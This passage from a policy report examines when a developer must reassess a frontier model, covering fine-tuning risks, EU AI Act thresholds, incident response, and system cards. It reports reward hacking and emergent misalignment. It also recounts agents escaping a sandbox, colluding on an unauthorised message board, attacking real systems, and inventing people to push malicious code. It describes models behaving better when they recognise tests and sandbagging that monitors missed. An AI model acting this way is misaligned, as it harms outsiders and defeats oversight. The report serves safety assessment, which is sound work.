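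*Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. AWS also offers to train models with published weights. In March 2026 it added reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 of them, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can train such models without using a company's service.

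The published checks on customers' models mostly concern harmful content. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the newest models customers could train, describes checks on the training data and the finished model. They cover violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. None of these checks measures whether training has made a model better at breaking into networks. Google's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning describes no safety checks, though Google may still run some.

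### Weaker safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the customer doesn't intend it. In 2023, as companies began letting customers train models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken safeguards. Harmless data did less damage than data chosen to cause harm, but developers have to take accidental damage seriously too, because most customers are presumably honest.

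Deliberate training can remove refusals almost completely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests but kept its general abilities, including its performance on a test of difficult science questions. A model that agreed to everything but could no longer reason would be of little use to an attacker.

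Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences weaken as training continues. Studies have also been hard to compare because they use different data and measures. *TamperBench* addresses this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. For now, M's developer shouldn't assume that refusals will survive a customer's training.

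The damage from fine-tuning depends on the model's other safeguards. Suppose M refuses 99% of harmful requests in March, and a customer's fine-tuned version refuses 90%. That version answers ten times as many harmful requests, unless a separate filter blocks them. A developer that hosts M can keep that filter, but people who download M's weights can leave it out.

Publishing one model's weights can also put a closed model at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. M's developer would therefore have a reason to retest M's safeguards after publishing the weights of a smaller relative of M, even if M hadn't changed.

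### Broad changes in behaviour

Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, might start giving malicious advice about money or health. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike a model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests, a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful answers to innocent questions.

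Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions bringing out much more of it than others. They also tried different training schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong example of a schedule that taught the task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere. This experiment covered only one task, so other kinds of training may still avoid the problem, but a developer can't count on fixing it by adjusting the schedule.

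The effect is easy to miss because it is uneven. Suppose a customer's version of M misbehaves on 5% of ordinary questions and the developer tries 20, chosen at random. The chance that none reveals the problem is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 questions, the chance falls to 0.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' activations (the numbers a network calculates internally as it reads a prompt) before the narrow training. From these they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. If this works for frontier models, M's developer could choose mainly the questions most likely to get misaligned answers.

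Reinforcement fine-tuning can also go wrong if the grader is badly designed. OpenAI and Microsoft warn customers about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the job properly. A customer that rewards M for every support ticket it closes may teach M to close tickets without solving the problems. The customer might be slow to notice because its own scores would go up.

### Greater dangerous skill

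Training can also make a model more capable of causing severe harm. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars for computing, good training software and specialist data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

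The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version did better than the human experts. The biology version was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model.

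Cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges and tested it on a separate professional-level set, where its small gain was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, including extra attempts and training on a stronger model's successful runs, added no more than 4 percentage points.

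Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding a web browser. They explain the smaller cyber improvement by noting that the original model never refused the cyber tests and that browsing rarely helped with them. A developer that already tests a copy with a browser and no refusals will therefore have measured much of the biology gain before it trains a worst-case version.

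OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That conclusion was reasonable for gpt-oss but is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The cyber version often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. A newer model without those weaknesses might benefit more from specialist training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

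OpenAI also considered how much danger gpt-oss would add beyond that of existing open models. It found that another open model performed at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues point out that if developers rely on this comparison alone, a series of releases could each add a little danger and together reach a dangerous level. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

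### What to do before opening access

M's developer should first build its own worst-case version of M, using stronger training than it will allow customers. The test tasks must differ from the training tasks, or a high score may only show that M has memorised the answers. If the developer trains M on 100 of its 200 cyber tasks, it has 100 left for the test. Suppose the worst-case version solves 45 of them. The safety justification allows a score of up to 50%, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out a true rate above that. To rule it out with 95% confidence, the developer would need a score of 45% on about 270 unseen tasks.

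The worst-case result covers customers' training only if customers can't go further than the developer did. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further limit. M's developer could set a firm cap of, say, $50,000 and spend $500,000 on its own worst-case fine-tuning. The cap should apply to all the training behind a model, because OpenAI and Google both let customers start from a model they have already fine-tuned, and ten successive $50,000 jobs would match the developer's spending. Even with a generous budget, the developer can miss a clever method or lack a specialist dataset that a customer has.

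Screening the training data can stop obvious misuse, but it is less useful against data with both good and bad uses, such as a security company's records of how it tests its clients' networks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that harmful training data can look completely innocent. The developer has to inspect graders too, since harmless prompts can train a model to attack systems if the grader rewards successful break-ins. Microsoft has been privately testing graders that run on a customer's own server, which would let the customer keep the scoring rule secret. M's developer could refuse graders it can't read.

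The next step is to test each customer's finished model before it goes live. The developer can rerun its safeguard regression tests and ask a range of ordinary questions to look for emergent misalignment. Running all 200 cyber tasks costs about $2,000 per model, so testing 500 customer models would cost $1 million, the same as the hypothetical price of one full reassessment. A sensible compromise is to run the cyber tasks on every model trained for programming or security and on a random sample of the others. All these tests can still miss a model that behaves well until it sees a phrase known only to the attacker, a danger that *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* also describes.

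Developers can also limit who gets access to fine-tuning. When OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, it offered the feature to verified organisations, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Vetting makes deliberate misuse harder and gives the developer somebody to contact if a model causes trouble. It doesn't prevent accidents, and an attacker may steal a trusted customer's account.

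If M's developer can do only some of this, it should probably run the worst-case test first, because one result can cover the dangerous skills of many customers' models. Customers can change their models' behaviour in too many ways for one test to cover, so the developer has to check that behaviour in the models themselves.

OpenAI keeps customers' fine-tuned models running until it retires the model they started from. If M's developer did the same, repairing M's safeguards in June would not repair the versions customers had trained from the March weights. The developer needs a list of those versions so it can retest or withdraw them. It also needs to run a new worst-case test on each version of M that it lets customers fine-tune. With a release every four weeks, it may prefer to open only one or two versions a year.

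### Who must reassess a modified model in the EU

The AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission published guidelines in 2025 to fill the gap. Under these guidelines, the modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model, and so legally responsible for it, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

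This threshold applies only to outside companies. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original developer is always part of the same model's lifecycle, so M's developer keeps its duties if it trains M again. An outside company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, so it would have to assess what its training changed, while M's developer would remain responsible for the original model.

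If the outside company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed figure instead. The law firm Freshfields gives this as one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. M took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so, oddly, a company that can't estimate M's compute would use one sixth of the figure used by a company that knows it.

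| Who trains M further | Operations used | Threshold | Presumed to be a new provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer | Any number | None | No, it is already the provider |
| A customer that knows M's training compute | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| A customer that can't estimate it | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A customer that knows M's training compute | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The two customers that use 6 × 10²⁴ operations do the same training, but the Commission would presume only the one that doesn't know M's training compute to be a provider. M's developer could therefore spare its customers legal duties by telling them how much compute it used to train M.

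A more serious objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly and materially changed what the models could do. It also notes that few current modifications are likely to reach one third of the original compute. If four companies in turn each trained M with a tenth of its original compute, they would add 40% in total, but none of them would reach the threshold unless the Commission counted their work together.

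The main argument for the line is that it is easy to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as a way to avoid treating every modification as a new model, so that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. A small company that trains M to answer questions about its products could hardly run a full assessment, and requiring one would do little for safety.

Staying below one third may not be a complete defence. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, from another law firm, describes the compute figure as a rule of thumb and a significant change as the real test. On that reading, a customer that used a tenth of M's compute and raised M's score from 80 tasks to 150 might still become a provider. The Commission's explanation refers only to the compute figure, so the customer couldn't be sure whether it had.

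The gap matters less when M runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can see that customers are training M, and the EU code requires it to act if a material change undermines its safety justification. If M's weights are public, its developer may never learn what a modifier has done, and a modifier below the threshold may conclude it has nothing to assess. The developer's worst-case test before publication could then be the only assessment anyone makes of the modified model's dangers.

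## Responding to outside reports, incidents and evidence that tests were wrong

M's developer can schedule tests of a new tool or a fine-tuning service, but it can't control when outside evidence appears. An outsider may find that M is more capable than the March assessment suggested, or a similar model may do something nobody had tested for. The developer then has to decide whether the evidence is sound, how quickly to act and whether to keep selling M in the meantime.

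### How the news reaches a developer

Measure 3.5 of the EU code requires "post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model for as long as it is on the market. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods. Some invite people to report what they find, for example through feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels or bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). In others, the developer searches for information in places such as public forums, software repositories and known malware.

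Different methods suit different discoveries. Bug bounties probably work best for jailbreaks, because the finder can demonstrate one quickly and wants the payment. A criminal who learns that M can break into company networks has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the developer is more likely to find out from malware or from its own logs. Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, but few would notice if a model got better at a dangerous skill.

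Outside evaluators can look for such gains directly. The code requires developers to give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If a version has a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works, evaluators get that too. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, or train models on their tests without permission. They can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. But the code doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate, and the duty to give access doesn't apply to any risk on which a model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

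Outside results can appear long after a release. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network the UK's AISI had built. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for three months by then. A result like this may mean that a model can do more than its developer assumed. It also means that the test can no longer distinguish models that barely beat it from much stronger ones.

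Under the code, an incident or near miss involving a "similar model" is also a possible reason to reassess, even if another developer made that model. M's developer can follow these cases in public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which lists AISI's July test incident as *Incident 1633*.

The shortest deadlines are for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. For reassessing the model, the code specifies only "a reasonable amount of time".

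The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wants developers to rely more on monitoring after release. Its *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before using the model widely inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only during monitored use afterwards. Some problems arise only in long jobs on real networks, which are hard to reproduce in a day. Monitoring can't replace tests before release, though, because it may detect a severe harm only after it has happened.

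### From a report to a decision

Suppose a researcher tells M's developer on 8 June that M solves 110 of the 200 cyber tasks with a free scaffold. The developer should first try to reproduce the result, which requires the researcher's transcripts, scaffold, token budget and exact model version. The version is easy to get wrong. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's finding that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated network "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone repeating this test with the launch version might have failed and wrongly dismissed the finding.

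Reproducing a result also guards against luck. Suppose 20 outside groups each test M on 200 similar tasks of their own, and M's true success rate is 48%, or 96 tasks. Each result has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. The highest result, which would get the most publicity, would therefore be around 109 tasks, even though M's true ability is below the limit of 100. But if the developer gets a lower score than the researcher did, the developer may be worse at eliciting M's abilities, so it should ask the researcher to repeat the test before closing the case.

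If the developer confirms the result of 110 tasks, it next compares that result with what the safety justification assumed. The developer should treat the limit of 100 tasks as exceeded because anyone can download this scaffold, even though the limit strictly covers only configurations the developer sells and it doesn't sell this one. M therefore needs a reassessment, but probably not an immediate withdrawal, because the result is still below the 130 tasks at which the developer believes M would become dangerous.

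The developer can base its deadline on the code's other figures. If a full assessment takes 20 business days and a researcher may have to wait at most 30 before publishing, the developer has ten left to reproduce the result and repair safeguards. If it takes longer, attackers may read about the problem before anyone has dealt with it. In this case the scaffold is already public, so the developer should move faster.

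Meanwhile, it has four options:

| Interim choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep serving M | The result fits within the justification, or looks minor and nobody has reproduced it | People remain exposed if the report is right |
| Restrict M | One tool, setting or group of customers accounts for most of the added risk | Attackers may find a way round |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent update caused the problem | It doesn't help if the earlier version has the same ability |
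| Withdraw M | Severe harm could follow soon and no narrower measure would prevent it | Honest users lose access, and downloaded weights stay in circulation |

A rollback worked for GPT-4o because an update had caused the problem. It wouldn't work here, since the March weights themselves solve 110 tasks. The developer might instead monitor its API traffic for the scaffold and cap the computing that unverified customers can buy.

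Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how likely the report is to be right. Let *q* be the probability that M's risk is unacceptable, *h* the expected weekly harm that the restriction would prevent in that case, and *c* the weekly cost of restricting M. The developer should restrict M when

*q* × *h* > *c*.

If *h* is $10 million and *c* is $1 million (both invented figures), a 10% chance is enough to justify restricting M. The length of the investigation doesn't change this threshold, because a longer investigation raises the cost and the benefit of the restriction in the same proportion. The developer therefore can't justify leaving M unrestricted by saying that it will soon know more.

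Measure 4.2 of the code has a similar range of responses. If a developer finds a model's risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Including foreseeable risks is useful because the developer must then act before the risks become unacceptable. But Measure 4.2 doesn't cover how to handle a credible report that the developer is still checking, and a developer could argue that its old decision stands until a new one replaces it. M's developer could close this gap by stating in its safety framework that a confirmed result above the limit suspends the March decision.

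A government can also force an interim restriction, as the US government did with Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July. Customers were without the model for 19 days, or about 12 business days, which is less than the code's 20 business days for a full assessment. Lifting a restriction doesn't show that a model has become safer. M's developer should record whether a suspension ended because of new tests, new safeguards or only a change of policy, since the safety justification can rely on new tests and safeguards but not on a policy change.

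### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in its August review that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The findings cast doubt on several kinds of evidence. Tests of one agent couldn't have revealed behaviour that depended on hundreds of agents exchanging messages. A score also means less if the model may have learned how the test awards points. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox (an isolated computing environment), so other developers had reason to check theirs.

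After the break-in, OpenAI promised to reassess how it develops frontier models. Before OpenAI publicly released its next frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders during a simulated cyber exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-6 Astra had done much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their permissions. Both results may be right, because the tests used different tasks and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. But a developer with only OpenAI's result might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

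OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. While preparing material for METR in August, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and then a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

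Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open and the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Anthropic had responded commendably quickly, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, but a first explanation produced that fast should be provisional.

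In a retest using a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The retests also showed that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. This evidence would have required rewriting a safety justification based on those monitors, but not one based on the classifiers.

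Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added a classifier that stops a model from probing or escaping its test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each sandbox is sealed and each task solvable, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false. It regards such pauses as a kind of pacing, in which a company puts safety before speed. It argues that slowing the whole industry would need coordination between companies and governments.

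### AISI's test of Mythos 5

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it had run a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the institute. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

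AISI stopped the runs within an hour and then had to reassess its own testing as well as the model. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. It admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Triggers in rules and company policies mostly concern the safety of a model's users and the public, but a stronger model can also make an old test environment unsafe.

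Some of the instructions were also faulty and made the exercise look impossible without breaking the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). However, AISI also saw agents go beyond what was allowed in some runs that had a permitted solution.

Researchers disagreed about how much the incident revealed about the models. In Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She worried that talk of AI going rogue would obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought it more significant that similar behaviour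 had appeared at several companies, all of which had strong reasons to prevent it. Retesting with the human errors corrected can show whether the behaviour persists.

AISI did this by rerunning the worst case in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers started from the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

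After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even the low end is too high when a model has been told not to attack people.

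Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three of them when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, the result is a warning to any developer that tests behaviour mainly by asking questions. If M's March assessment relied on such answers, its developer should repeat that part of the assessment with long tasks, even if M has had no incident of its own.

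In response to the case, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, as iTnews reported in August. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of its testing could resume.

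The incident's implications for customers are less clear. AISI tested configurations that were not on public sale, so the result doesn't apply directly to Fable 5. But invited partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers, so the test was closer to their situation. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing extra practices for these partners, which suggests that it had chosen to keep serving them in the meantime.

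### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on 23 October, almost three months after the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved better in simulations, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

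There is some evidence that better training improved behaviour, and some that models behaved well because they recognised the test. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5, which did best, more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that mention this generally don't attack. The cause matters to a developer because improvements from training should carry over to real use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

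A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Let *o* be the share of test runs in which a model misbehaves and *a* the share in which it recognises the test. If it never misbehaves when it recognises one, its rate of misbehaviour in the other runs is

*u* = *o* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose that in March M misbehaved in 6% of runs and recognised the test in 30%, so *u* was 6 / 0.7, or about 9%. The June version misbehaves in 1% of runs and recognises the test in 90%, so *u* is 1 / 0.1, or 10%. The misbehaviour rate in tests would have fallen to a sixth of its March level, although M would be no better in situations it took to be real.

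UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, 100 test runs would include only four in which the model had not raised the possibility. If it behaved well in all four, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Good results from the other 96 runs wouldn't rule this out, because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test.

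A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5, for example, often justified its attacks by saying that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the incident because its awareness of simulation was so high. A developer therefore has to separate runs in which M thinks its targets are unreal from runs in which it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

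The formula has limits too. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the runs in which it notices nothing may be unusual in other ways. Some models say they are in a simulation when they are in real use, so their behaviour in tests may carry over to real use better than the formula suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has said it is simulated. That seems right, since the model in AISI's July incident said something similar while acting against real people.

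A model's recognition that it is being tested can trigger reassessment because it undermines the evidence behind the existing assessment, which the EU code counts as grounds for a new one. M's developer could record the recognition rate in March and set a limit on how far it may rise before the behavioural tests no longer count as evidence. If the June version exceeds that limit, the developer needs more realistic tests or closely monitored use by a small group, even if M's scores have improved. Recognition has less effect on a justification that rests on M being unable to cause severe harm, unless M also deliberately underperforms on capability tests.

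Closer monitoring may not fully make up for weaker tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misconduct and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If M's developer responds to a high recognition rate by relying more on monitors that read M's reasoning, it should first plant known examples of misconduct in its records and check how many the monitors catch.

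## What developers publish when they update a model

After testing the June update, M's developer has to decide how much to tell people outside the company. Customers and researchers rely mainly on what it publishes to judge the update. In the past year, what developers publish about an update has ranged from a full system card to nothing.

### The documents in use

Developers usually publish a full system card with a major new model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and another on 29 September about dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. The dots appendix sets a good precedent because it documents a new product built on an existing model.

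For smaller updates, OpenAI often writes an addendum that covers what is new and refers readers to an earlier card for the rest. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, so readers probably need both for a full picture of Terra.

A changelog entry is even shorter. On 30 July, OpenAI announced in its developer changelog lower prices for two GPT-5.6 models and a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. OpenAI did not mention safety tests in the entry, although cheaper or faster computing can help an attacker.

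System cards can also have change logs, such as the one in the GPT-6 Astra card, which gives the date and content of each edit, including corrected scores on a medical test that OpenAI had misconfigured. Changes to the model's public announcement were harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI posted the announcement, withdrew it and republished it with different benchmark figures that seemed to favour Astra. Some of those figures later changed again. OpenAI said the withdrawal was unrelated to the figures. A dated list of corrections would have shown readers which numbers had changed and why.

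Other companies use similar documents. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists changes in safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports as well as cards for individual models.

Some versions get no report of their own. The system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covers GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more compute. Other reports arrive late. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress on 3 October 2025, but did not publish its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October. That delay may have done little harm, since OpenAI reports that the update cut undesirable responses by 65–80%, but it would matter much more for an update that weakened a safeguard.

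### Reading the GPT-5.2 report

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 is a useful example because it is fairly thorough but still leaves a careful reader with questions. OpenAI published the report, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on 11 December 2025, the day it introduced the model. The report is about 25 pages long and covers two versions, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers.

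OpenAI compares the GPT-5.2 models with different older models depending on the test. Most of the safety tables use GPT-5.1, the language test uses GPT-5, and the cyber section relies mainly on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. The older models' scores come from their latest versions, so they may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. Readers therefore can't safely add up the changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 by comparing successive reports.

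The report has very little on what OpenAI changed. Its training section describes general data sources and the use of reinforcement learning, but not how GPT-5.2's training differed from GPT-5.1's. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's tests suited the change.

OpenAI reran its dangerous capability tests on the final weights. It ran four tests in biology, three in cybersecurity and four in AI self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research). Two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, also tested the model. OpenAI gives the number of attempts for most of its own cyber tests, but no token limit. It reports that it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one public cyber benchmark because of technical problems with the other six.

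The first sentence of a reported result can leave out important details. OpenAI reports that no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80% on multiple-choice questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. But GPT-5.2 Thinking refused more questions than earlier models, and it scored 83.33% if refusals are counted as correct answers. This score overstates the model's knowledge, since it would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong. It is still the better figure to compare with a danger threshold, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

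The two versions also had quite different safety results. OpenAI says both generally matched or beat their predecessors on requests for forbidden content. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved in 10 of the 11 categories and kept a perfect score in the other, but GPT-5.2 Instant got worse in five, including hate, where its share of acceptable answers fell from 89.7% to 80.2%. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, so the failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower.

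GPT-5.2 Instant also became easier to jailbreak. It resisted 87.8% of attempts in one test, while GPT-5.1 Instant had resisted 97.6%, so the share of successful attempts rose about fivefold. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to grading errors and the rest to a real decline in one category, which it planned to investigate for future updates. It also noted that the new model did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, which had resisted 85%, but GPT-5.1 Instant is the more relevant comparison for deciding whether this update made things worse.

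A developer's explanation for a change in a score should be checked as carefully as the score itself. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a made-up answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts demanded an answer in a strict format, such as a single whole number. But the rate still rose from 34.1% to 54% with looser instructions, so the format can't be the whole explanation. In real traffic, however, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

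OpenAI carried over its biology rating to GPT-5.2 Thinking, treating the model as having reached the High threshold although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Carrying over a cautious rating is reasonable. OpenAI also carried over the safeguards described in the August 2025 GPT-5 card, which is harder to justify because the report includes no new test of the biological filters around the model. The report also gives no specific results or events that would make OpenAI repeat the assessment.

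On 24 April 2026, 134 days after publication, OpenAI added a section to the web version of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The section covers how well a monitor can detect misconduct by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking overall, and in tests of sandbagging OpenAI found what appeared to be genuine cases that the monitor couldn't catch. OpenAI dated the new section, but anyone using a saved copy of the December PDF wouldn't see it there. A developer that relied on monitoring GPT-5.2's reasoning needed this result in December, or at least a notice when it was added.

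### Carrying results over in the August update to GPT-5.6

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, four weeks after releasing the originals. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two sets of weights at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update report, published the same day, distinguishes them by month. It also explains which tests OpenAI left out, much more clearly than the GPT-5.2 report does.

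| | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GPT-5.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | All four rerun | Six of seven rerun |
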